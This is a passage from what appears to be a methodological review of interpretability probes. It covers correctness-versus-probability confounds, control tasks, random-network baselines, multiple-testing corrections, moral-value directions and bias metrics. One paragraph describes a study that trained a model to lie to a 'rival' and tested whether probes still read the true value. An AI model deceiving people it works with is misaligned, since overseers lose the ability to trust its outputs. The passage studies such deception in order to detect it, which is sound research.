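They hypothesize that before the model answers, there is a direction for how concentrated the mass is, which they measure as the sum of the squared masses. This sum equals the chance that two independent replies agree. It is 0.82 for masses of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.50 for two equal masses. Probes applied to the end of the question identified which of two questions had the more concentrated answers in 63% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. After the model answers, they expect a direction for the mass of that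 answer. This second direction is the alternative to correctness as an explanation of what probes detect.

### Setting correctness against mass

To separate correctness from mass, Yu and colleagues trained two probes, both with "correct" as the positive class. The first learned from pairs in which the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and the second from pairs in which the correct answer had much less. If probes learn correctness, both should work on new questions. If they learn mass, the second should associate low mass with "correct" and choose badly on ordinary questions.

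The test covered four models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion) and three datasets. ARC-Challenge tests correctness, BBQ tests social stereotypes and SafetyBench tests safety. The baseline picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per word fragment. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first probe beat this baseline and the second fell below it.

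A probe could score below the baseline without preferring wrong answers, because the baseline scored at least 50% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives 25%. But the labels were equally accurate in both conditions, and in every case, changing only their relation to probability mass determined whether the probe scored above or below the baseline.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues removed correct answers from the training data. They paired the most and least probable wrong answers to each of 100 questions and trained a probe to tell which of the two was more probable. They then used the probe to choose answers to new questions.

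| Model | ARC-Challenge: baseline | ARC-Challenge: probe trained on wrong answers | SafetyBench: baseline | SafetyBench: probe trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 78% | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 81% | 52% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 70% | 45% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 83% | 52% | 67% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained without any correct answers picked the correct one 78% of the time. Accuracy was higher when the training pairs had larger mass gaps. Probes for the same model trained to rank pairs with small, medium and large gaps chose correctly 55%, 74% and 79% of the time, respectively.

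These results weaken the case made by Armstrong and colleagues, because a direction can beat a log-probability baseline by a wide margin without any training on correctness. The baseline is also easy to beat because it scores only one wording of each answer, so it can miss an answer whose probability is spread over many wordings. A fairer comparison would be the model's choice between lettered options. If a probe doesn't beat that, there is little reason to think the activations contain knowledge the model doesn't use.

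However, the result has another possible explanation. The model may give some wrong answers more probability because they are nearly right. The probe could then have learned degrees of plausibility from the wrong answers, which would also let it identify the correct one.

### The steering vector that changed sides

Yu and colleagues also tested steering on Gemma 3 4B, using BBQ and SafetyBench. They averaged the differences between activations for correct and wrong answers, then added at most a tenth of that average to the model's activations as it processed new questions. They measured how much the log-probability of each answer changed.

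On both datasets, the same vector gave the larger gain to whichever answer already had the higher probability, whether it was correct or wrong. Someone who tested the vector only on questions the model usually gets right would have concluded that it promotes correct answers.

They had built the vector entirely from questions where the correct answer had more probability mass than the wrong one, so it could have represented either correctness or probability. A vector built from an equal mix of these questions and ones where the wrong answer had more mass might behave better. They also plotted vectors from the two kinds of question in two dimensions. The vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, although both were computed as "correct minus wrong". The plot shows only the two dimensions with the most variation, so the vectors may be less opposed in the full space.

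The main experiments used models with up to 14 billion parameters, and most used fixed lists of answers. All were base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. The effect was weaker when a model wrote out its own solutions. Yu and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model solve school maths problems 128 times each, and trained probes to pick a correct solution. The probe trained where correctness and mass agreed was right on 79% of 188 new problems. The other probe was right on 71%, even though the wrong answer had about four times the mass of the correct one in its training data. It may have found something besides mass, but it was choosing among 128 solutions to each problem, and even a random choice will usually be right when most of those are correct. In a further maths test of the four main models, both probes for Gemma 3 4B beat the baseline.

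Armstrong and colleagues report a result that is harder to explain by probability alone. They also extracted a direction from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The log-probability baseline scored only 29% to 40% there, so the correct answer often had a less probable wording. If their directions tracked only probability, the TruthfulQA direction should point roughly opposite to the ARC-Challenge one, with a cosine well below zero. But in two of the three models they compared, the cosine was within 0.15 of zero, and the TruthfulQA direction was still 72% to 81% accurate across five models. Something other than probability probably contributes, though it could be a shortcut, such as cautious wording in the correct answers.

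### Is mass a rival to truth?

A defender of correctness directions can reply that the model may give an answer a high probability because it represents the answer as correct. Mass would then be a consequence of what the direction measures, so the two would be correlated. The same question arose for van Loon and colleagues, whose control variable may have been part of the effect they were studying. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work consistent with this reply, in which calibrated log-probabilities tracked correctness.

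Yu and colleagues' experiments count against calling the direction "correctness", but they can't rule out that it represents what the model takes to be correct. When a model gives most of the probability to a wrong answer, it may do so because it represents that answer as correct. A direction for what the model takes to be correct would then favour the wrong answer too. Anyone using such a direction to catch a model's errors would miss exactly those that the model is confident about.

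Lu (2026) tested this more directly in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Lu had four chat models answer maths problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether its own answers were correct. The useful cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu extracted a mean-difference direction from correct and wrong answers in each subject and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87.

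Lu also separated the direction into a part associated with correctness and a part associated with the model's judgement. The second part transferred better in all eight tests, even after Lu adjusted for the length and average log-probability of each response. This supports the idea that the direction reflects the model's evaluation of an answer. But Lu adjusted for the probability of a single response, not for the answer's mass. A model that keeps arriving at the same wrong answer will probably also endorse it, so mass and judgement are hard to separate.

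One way to separate truth from answer probability is to make a model give answers that contradict what it has been told. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training with rewards, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival in every test, so the false answer was always more probable. A probe for the true value, trained only on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked almost all of them in the wrong order.

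That result may come from the training data rather than from the model no longer representing the truth. With allies, the true answer is always the answer that the task calls for, so a probe trained only on allies could learn either one. A probe that Jayabahu trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the rivals, so the activations contained the truth even when the model was about to state the opposite. This doesn't show that the model believed it, because the prompt stated the value and the probe may have read a stored copy. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples as the first. In a version where models had to infer the value, none of them lied reliably enough for a clear test.

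For ordinary questions, a model's judgement is therefore hard to separate from its answer probabilities, and it is a reasonable hypothesis that many of these directions track "what the model takes to be correct". "Correctness" is a poor name for a direction that tracks the model's judgement even when that judgement is wrong.

### Building examples that pull apart

Before naming a direction after a concept, researchers should list whatever else differs between their contrast examples. For each difference, they need examples in which it and the concept predict opposite results.

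| Claimed concept | Possible confound | Examples in which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gender association of a word | Frequency of "he" and "she" | Text in which "she" is more common than "he" |
| Correctness | Mass of the answer | Questions where a wrong answer has more mass |
| Correctness | The model's own judgement | Correct answers that the model rejects and wrong ones that it endorses |
| Truth | The answer that the task calls for | Prompts that call for a false answer |

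The score on examples where probability mass and correctness disagree has to be reported separately, because an overall average can hide a complete failure on them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs of answers, and the correct answer has more mass in 900 of them. A probe that tracks only mass scores 90% overall, and so does a probe that tracks correctness but makes random errors 10% of the time. On the 100 pairs where mass and correctness disagree, the first probe scores 0% and the second about 90%.

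Good results on the easy cases don't predict results on the hard ones. Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B with different prompts, and both classified new conversations with allies perfectly. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Including some of the hard cases in the training data can help fix what the probe learns, as long as the researcher holds others out for testing.

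Such cases can be rare, so researchers should also report how many they had. Two of Lu's additional tests on multiple-choice questions had only 13 and 4 correct answers that the model had rejected, and their results were inconclusive. When there are too few natural examples, researchers can sometimes create them, as Valentini and colleagues did by deleting sentences. Each confound needs its own set of examples, because a probe that passes the test for probability mass may still be tracking answer length.

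## Comparing the result with a baseline

Even when a probe passes every test for confounds, its score can be hard to interpret without a baseline. Most papers compare accuracy with guessing, which is often too easy to beat. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) describes a probe that uses a language model's activations to predict which of six levels of thinking a question requires, from recalling a fact to creating something new. The probe is right 90% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. But a classifier that used only the words in each question, without a language model, reached 73%. The words alone can account for about three-quarters of the probe's gain over guessing.

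A baseline is the score the same procedure gives when the claimed effect is absent. Researchers can remove the effect in several ways, and each rules out a different explanation. The table includes the model's input embeddings, the vectors for single words or word fragments that enter its first layer.

| Baseline | Question | What a tie with the baseline suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Can the probe reach this score when the labels mean nothing? | Chance or memorising explains the score |
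| Word counts or input embeddings | Do the words alone give the answer? | The later layers may add nothing |
| The same network with random weights | Did training the model matter? | The probe may rely on what any network passes on from its input |
| A matched set of unrelated concepts | Does the method find this pattern for any concepts? | The pattern comes from the method |

### Control tasks and selectivity

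A probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They invented a control task in which each distinct word gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. They then defined:

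selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, restricted to 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The unrestricted neural network has the highest accuracy on the real task, but it also learned nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, so a linear probe can also memorise a great deal.

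Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need baselines but objected that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe that ignores the rest of the sentence does best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its method got 74% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Random tags are easier to memorise if the activations identify each word clearly, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

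More recent work designs the random labels to test for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning back into the model will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so that a probe trained on them can use only position. All 50 real probes beat this control, with an AUROC that was higher by 0.28 on average in one model and 0.26 in the other.

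For a truth probe trained on sentences about cities, the equivalent would be to give each city a random label. Researchers can also test the probe only on cities absent from its training data, where memorised labels don't help.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with standard methods. They found places in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. This kind of analysis tests so many small regions that some will match by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

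*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration with the language model BERT. The researchers replaced all of its weights with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and checked, layer by layer, whether the main directions of variation correlated with the review being positive or negative. Although this network was untrained, some correlations had p below 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted the label better than chance.

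Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. If a researcher tests 200 meaningless directions, about ten will have p below 0.05. The paper calls this the easy case and distinguishes four faults behind misleading findings:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the seed or the sample, or the researcher has not corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, as a single direction would for a concept that needs two.
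- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a probe can read sentiment from the activations, and the researcher reports that the network computes sentiment.

Baselines help with estimation error and mismatched claims. They don't help much with non-identifiability, because several explanations may all beat the same baseline.

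The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is about 0.01 with 100 random networks and 0.048 with 20, so even a small number of networks can give a usable test.

The researchers applied the test to three properties, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks.

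The third property was the latitude and longitude of places. Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier read these coordinates from language models, as possible evidence that the models represent space. The researchers used a small model, Pythia-160M, kept its trained input embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. A probe after the random layers explained about 38%, and one after the trained layers did slightly better than that. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, but a difference measured in standard deviations can be large even when the gain is modest.

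### Why random networks score well

A network with random weights still preserves information about its input. It starts from the same vector each time a word occurs, so a probe can learn which vectors go with which label. Suppose "wonderful" has the vector (1, 2) and "dreadful" has (2, −1). A probe with weights (−0.2, 0.6) gives them scores of 1 and −1. With hundreds of dimensions, a probe can do this for hundreds of words at once, and film reviews contain many words that show whether the reviewer liked the film.

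*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this explanation using a different method. Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into a few active "features" drawn from a large learned set. A language model then describes each feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In the larger models they tested, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, these scores were similar for trained and random weights. But when they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few particular words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the average score did not reflect this difference.

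In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. These versions scored almost as well on interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 versus 0.90).

Beating a random network is therefore a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. A trained model might do better than a random network on honesty because its vectors for "fib" and "lie" are similar, which helps a probe with words it has not seen but has little to do with honesty. A harder test uses examples whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a question requires, and tests them on 220 questions with misleading wording. The probes were right about the misleading aspect 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers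 that used only the text.

A tie with a random network doesn't prove that the information is absent either. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. But the probe could memorise only about 65% of the random tags from the trained layer, compared with 76% from the untrained one, so its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe probably relied more on grammatical information there.

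Hewitt and Liang also cite work by Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained networks clearly beat untrained ones when the probe had fewer training examples. A probe that memorises words must be trained on each one, which is unnecessary if it can extract grammar from the activations. BERT's sentiment result might also change if the probe had fewer training examples, or if it were tested on reviews with words it wasn't trained on.

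### Ninety-six probes and sixteen test sentences

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used several of these baselines to support a claim about values. The study covers six concerns from Moral Foundations Theory in psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, it uses 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained 96 probes, one for each concern in each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe had 64 training sentences, 16 test sentences and 2,048 weights, one for each dimension of the activation.

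A probe has 2,048 weights and only 64 equations to satisfy, one per training sentence. Unless some activations are exact linear combinations of others, it can fit any labels perfectly, even ones chosen by coin flips. Accuracy on the training sentences therefore doesn't show whether the probe has learned anything, and only accuracy on the test sentences can.

Chance can also produce good scores on 16 test sentences. The probability of getting at least 12 right by guessing is:

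(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 0.038

A probe that guesses on 16 two-choice questions has a probability of (1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536, or about 0.038, of getting at least 12 right. The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 right. Among 96 independent probes that only guess, we would expect about four to reach 75% accuracy. If a researcher reported only those four, each with p below 0.05, they would look like a discovery.

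The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 96 tests, the threshold is about 0.0005, so a probe needs at least 15 correct answers out of 16 to pass. In the study, 95 of the 96 probes got at least 15 right and the other got 14, so guessing is not a plausible explanation.

Reblitz-Richardson ran the same analysis on the model before training and average accuracy was 51%, so random weights are not a plausible explanation either. This differs from the sentiment result for BERT, probably because each moral sentence had a closely matched neutral one and 64 examples are too few to memorise much vocabulary. The trained model's probes already did well in the first layer, though, so individual words such as "betrayed" may carry much of the information. A classifier that uses only word counts would be a good test of that.

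### Choosing the best layer

The Bonferroni correction can be too strict for probes on different layers. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, and all the probes share the same test sentences, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A permutation test takes this into account if it repeats the researcher's choice of layer. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe in every layer, records only the best score, and does this many times:

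p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least as high) / (number of shuffles + 1)

Comparing the best layer's score on real data with the average layer's score on shuffled data would be unfair, because the best of many scores is high even when there is no real effect. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about papers that compare two models and report their most similar pair of layers. If both models have 32 layers, that pair is selected from 1,024.

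The correction can change the conclusion. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a search through 32 layers for effects involving pairs of demographic traits, such as education and income. In three cases, the paper would have named the wrong layer without the correction, because the layer with the largest average effect failed the corrected test while a layer with a smaller but steadier effect passed.

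The same test can include other baselines. The score in *Excess Separability* (2026) is the highest accuracy in any layer minus the accuracy of a classifier that uses only nuisance features, and the test recalculates both for every shuffle. With 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles, this takes seconds on a laptop for probes whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. It takes much longer for logistic probes, which need refitting for every shuffle.

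### Unrelated concepts as a baseline

Reblitz-Richardson's main claim is that the six moral directions are distinct but share a common component, based on their average cosine of 0.26 in layer 7. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions have an average cosine of about zero, but they are too weak a baseline, because any probes that separate striking sentences from neutral ones might share a component.

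Reblitz-Richardson therefore built six more probes in the same way for concepts unrelated to morality: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. Each probe was perfectly accurate in its best layer, so the low cosine does not mean that the probes failed to learn their concepts.

A third set of probes shows how easily the method could have created the overlap. When six non-moral concepts all shared a single set of 40 neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. Simple geometry gives nearly the same number. Let a and b be the average activations for two concepts and n the average for the neutral sentences, and suppose that all three have length 1 and are at right angles. The two directions are a − n and b − n, and their cosine is:

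(a − n) · (b − n) / (|a − n| |b − n|) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The concepts are unrelated, but both directions point away from the same neutral sentences. Steering vectors for different concepts would overlap for the same reason if researchers built them all with the same neutral prompts. The moral probes avoid this because each concern has its own neutral sentences.

These comparisons are good evidence that the method did not create the overlap between moral directions, but weaker evidence that the overlap is about morality. Care, fairness and loyalty are related concepts, while tense, topic and grammaticality have little to do with one another, so another set of related concepts, such as six emotions, might also have an average cosine of 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson notes that moral sentences are often emotional and that the study did not test a matched set of emotional concepts. The untrained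 model's moral directions had an average cosine of 0.06, so a small part of the overlap may come from the wording of the sentences.

The choice of baseline also mattered in a study of moral dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, such as care against authority, and measured how much of each dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two concerns. The average was 11.8%, more than 100 times the 0.1% expected for a random direction. But all the moral directions overlap, so a fairer baseline is the plane of two concerns that don't appear in the dilemma. That baseline gave 4.4%, which reduces the ratio to 2.7. The 11.8% and 4.4% come from the best layer for each dilemma. Averaged over all layers, they are 9.1% and 3.9%, a ratio of 2.3.

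### Tests that could not have found a difference

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the six concerns form two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions in the same group were more similar than directions in different groups, and compared the result with that for every other split into two groups of three. Six concerns can be split this way in only ten ways, so p would have been 0.10 even if the predicted grouping had ranked first. The test therefore could not give a significant result on any data, just like a WEAT with too few words.

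The lowest p-value in any layer was 0.40, and the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth out of ten. Reblitz-Richardson calls this "no evidence" for the grouping but does not claim it proves the grouping is absent.

Another result disappeared after a change of scale. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much noise it took to push a probe's accuracy below 60%.

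| Probes | Noise needed, in raw units | Noise needed, relative to typical activation size |
|---|---|---|
| Single concerns | 5.02 | 10.0 |
| All dilemmas together | 3.81 | 10.0 |
| Each type of dilemma | 3.55 | 9.31 |

The dilemma texts produced smaller activations, so the same noise was relatively stronger for them. This affected the raw figures, in which the model appears to encode simple moral concepts more robustly than complex ones. When the noise was scaled to the activations, the ordering almost vanished, and Reblitz-Richardson dropped the claim of greater robustness. However, the first two groups of probes both reached 10, the strongest noise tested, and might still differ at higher levels, so the scaled result doesn't show that the probes are equally robust.

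A threshold for reliability needs a baseline as well. To check whether 32 training pairs were enough to determine a direction, Reblitz-Richardson drew new sets of 32 from them at random, allowing repeats, and retrained the probes. A direction counted as stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.8, and most directions in layers 6 to 15 met this standard, with values up to 0.85. But the new sets reuse the original pairs, so even pure noise would agree with itself to some extent. Suppose that the differences within pairs are random, have equal length and are at right angles to one another. For a direction computed as the mean of n such differences, the expected cosine is roughly:

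1 / √(2 − 1/n) = 0.71 for n = 32

The baseline for a trained probe will be somewhat different, and researchers can estimate it by randomly swapping "moral" and "neutral" within pairs before resampling. Still, a cosine of 0.8 is less reassuring against a baseline of 0.71 than against a baseline of zero. The higher baseline does not account for the overlap between moral directions, because independent noise would pull their average cosine towards zero.

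New sentences are a stronger test of reliability. Reblitz-Richardson also extracted directions from published moral vignettes by other researchers, this time in a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The cosines between these directions and the matching original ones were between 0.07 and 0.21. Random directions would have cosines closer to zero, but we would expect some agreement if all moral directions share a component. The two "care" directions match each other specifically only if their cosine is higher than the cosine between "care" from one set and "loyalty" from the other.

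## Checking the score against behaviour

Even if two sets of sentences give the same direction, that direction may not predict what a model does. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare the score with a criterion, an independent measure of whatever they want the score to predict. For example, an exam is valid for selecting medical students if people with higher marks go on to do better at medical school. The same exam may be useless for selecting bus drivers, so a score is valid only for a particular purpose.

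### Embedding bias and errors in applications

Researchers who measured bias in embeddings were often worried about the programs that use them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT scores predict the errors of such programs. WEAT was originally meant to show that word vectors contain the same associations that the Implicit Association Test finds in people. Later researchers used it as a predictor, assuming that methods that lowered the WEAT score would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call this shift "a somewhat muddy logical journey" and knew of no earlier study that had confirmed the assumption.

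To test it, the researchers needed many embeddings with different amounts of bias. They started with word2vec and fastText embeddings and changed the bias in two ways. The first was to remove less than 5% of the training text. Removing sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", reduces bias, and removing sentences that contradict one increases it. The second was to edit the finished vectors with an algorithm that moves chosen words together or apart. To reduce bias, they moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", and to increase it they did the reverse.

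They then trained programs that used these embeddings for two tasks. In coreference resolution, the program identifies whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a biased program may link "she" to the nurse. In hate speech detection, the program classifies tweets, and it is biased if it does worse on tweets about one group. For both tasks, they measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the program's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

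They tested hate speech detection in both English and Spanish, but coreference only in English, because grammatical gender reveals the answer in Spanish. They also had to rewrite the WEAT word lists for Spanish. In the existing translation, almost all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, like "ciencia" and "escultura", which distorts any comparison with male and female words.

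They compared hundreds of trained models across 32 combinations of task, embedding method, WEAT test and error measure. They describe the correlations as follows.

| Task and type of bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English, gender | Moderate positive for precision and recall | None |
| Hate speech, English, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
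| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | Negative for precision | Positive for recall, only after changes to the training text |

For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation, but for recall the correlation was moderately positive when the vectors were edited and moderately negative when the training text was changed.

WEAT did best on coreference with word2vec, where the test and the task both depend on links between gender and careers. Detecting abusive tweets has little to do with whether "programmer" is close to "he", so a WEAT with more relevant words might have predicted those errors better. But that doesn't explain why WEAT failed on coreference with fastText. Even before any changes to the embeddings, the choice of embedding method could reverse the bias. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points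 lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied only classification programs that use static embeddings. They expect that more complicated models would not improve the correlation between bias scores and behaviour. That is a reasonable guess, but a language model's activations are part of the system whose behaviour we want to predict, so the correlation could be stronger there.

### Embeddings and occupational statistics

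WEAT scores can correlate with real-world statistics even when they fail to predict a program's errors. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between occupations' gender scores and the share of women in each occupation. They also scored 50 first names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Taylor, and found a correlation of 0.84 with the share of people with each name who were women, according to the 1990 US census. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 between gender scores for occupations and British employment statistics.

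*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the Google News embedding with US employment figures for 2015. It used a different score, based on how far an occupation's vector is from the average vector for male words and from the average for female words. The score explained 46% of the variation in the logarithm of women's share of each occupation, equivalent to a correlation of 0.68.

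They repeated the comparison with a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990, and found a significant correlation in every one. The scale was also stable, with a score of −0.05 meaning that about 12% of an occupation's workers were women in every decade. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score moved steadily towards zero as women's share of these occupations rose. That trend is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that rise over the same decades will be correlated. The correlation across occupations within each decade is stronger evidence.

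Garg and colleagues also used the stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. These ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding scores, compared with 41% for the employment figures. In a regression with both, only the ratings were still significant. The embedding therefore seems to reflect what people believe about jobs more closely than who does them, as one might expect, since it was learned from people's writing.

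These results are compatible with those of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues because they compare different things. The occupational studies compare words within one embedding, for example to test whether "nurse" is more female than "engineer". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compare embeddings to test whether those with higher WEAT scores produce less fair programs. Every embedding in a set could rank occupations much as the labour statistics do, while the differences in fairness between the programs came from something else, such as the labelled examples used to train them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT for studying bias in human texts.

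### How noise lowers a correlation

Two measures can also have a low correlation because one or both are noisy. If their errors are independent of each other and of the true values:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Here reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. If the true correlation is 0.6 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. A study of 20 models could easily miss the relationship, because the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.3 would run from about −0.16 to 0.66.

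The formula also puts a rough lower limit on reliability. A true correlation cannot be greater than 1, so an observed correlation of 0.90 is likely only if the product of the two reliabilities is about 0.81 or more. The gender scores of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues must therefore have been quite reliable for comparing occupations. They could still be unreliable for comparing embeddings, if the embeddings differ from one another much less than occupations do.

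Noise could therefore explain some of the missing correlations in the study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, although they reduced the problem by creating embeddings with both more and less bias than usual. Noise doesn't explain the moderate negative correlations well, because independent errors pull a correlation towards zero but don't reverse it. The study tested so many combinations that a few of the correlations may be due to chance, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that one of the Spanish results is.

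Researchers can estimate reliability by repeating each measurement with new seeds, word lists or prompts, and then divide the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. They should also report the uncorrected correlation, because the correction is sensitive to errors in the reliability estimates. If someone wrongly estimated both reliabilities as 0.2 in the example above, the corrected correlation would be 1.5, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

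Errors shared by the probe's score and the measure of behaviour can raise the correlation between them. This can happen when the same language model labels the texts used to train the probe and later judges the behaviour that the probe should predict, because the model's mistakes will appear in both measures.

### Reading values during a conversation

Recent studies of values in language models often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and security, tend to conflict.

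Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, used a linear probe to track these values through ten-turn conversations. A second language model played a user with a decision to make, such as whether to leave a stable job for one with more freedom. The researchers pushed the assistant towards one value and the simulated user towards the same value or the opposite one. After each turn, they ran the text through the assistant model again without steering and subtracted the probe's score for one value from its score for the other.

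The three assistant models' probes matched crowd workers' labels with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on short scenarios and arguments that Liscio and colleagues had held out of the training data. They had also used these texts to choose the layer, but the layers differed so little that this hardly matters. Results for individual values differed more than these averages suggest. On held-out model-written texts with graded labels, the rank correlation between probe scores and labels for Qwen3-14B was 0.76 for security and only 0.24 for power, although power was one of the study's four values.

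The criterion was therefore labels on separate texts, not the assistant's behaviour in conversation. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the probe against human judgements. In one of their steering methods, another language model rated how far each reply favoured the intended value. Comparing those ratings with the probe's scores would be an easy first check.

This matters for their main finding, that a model's existing preference usually decides the outcome when the assistant and the user pull in opposite directions. Without steering, the models scored higher on self-direction than on security, and higher on universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) than on power. In 39 of the 48 opposing cases, the average score stayed on the side the model already favoured.

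A constant error in the probe could produce the same pattern. Suppose the probe adds 0.5 in favour of self-direction to the score of any conversation in which someone asks for advice. If the true averages are 0.2 when the assistant favours self-direction and −0.2 when the user does, the probe's averages will be 0.7 and 0.3. Both favour self-direction, although only the first true average does. Liscio and colleagues set the zero point using the probe's training texts, which were not conversations like these. They could check that zero point by scoring conversations that people had judged to be balanced.

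Comparisons between conditions are safer, because a constant error cancels out. For example, the assistant's score moved towards whichever value the simulated user favoured. But steering sometimes damaged the text. When Liscio and colleagues added a vector for security to Qwen3-14B's activations, coherence fell from about 84 out of 100 to 25 or less, as the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The probe still gives such text a score, even though it is hard to tell what value the text expresses.

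### Values with and without a prompt

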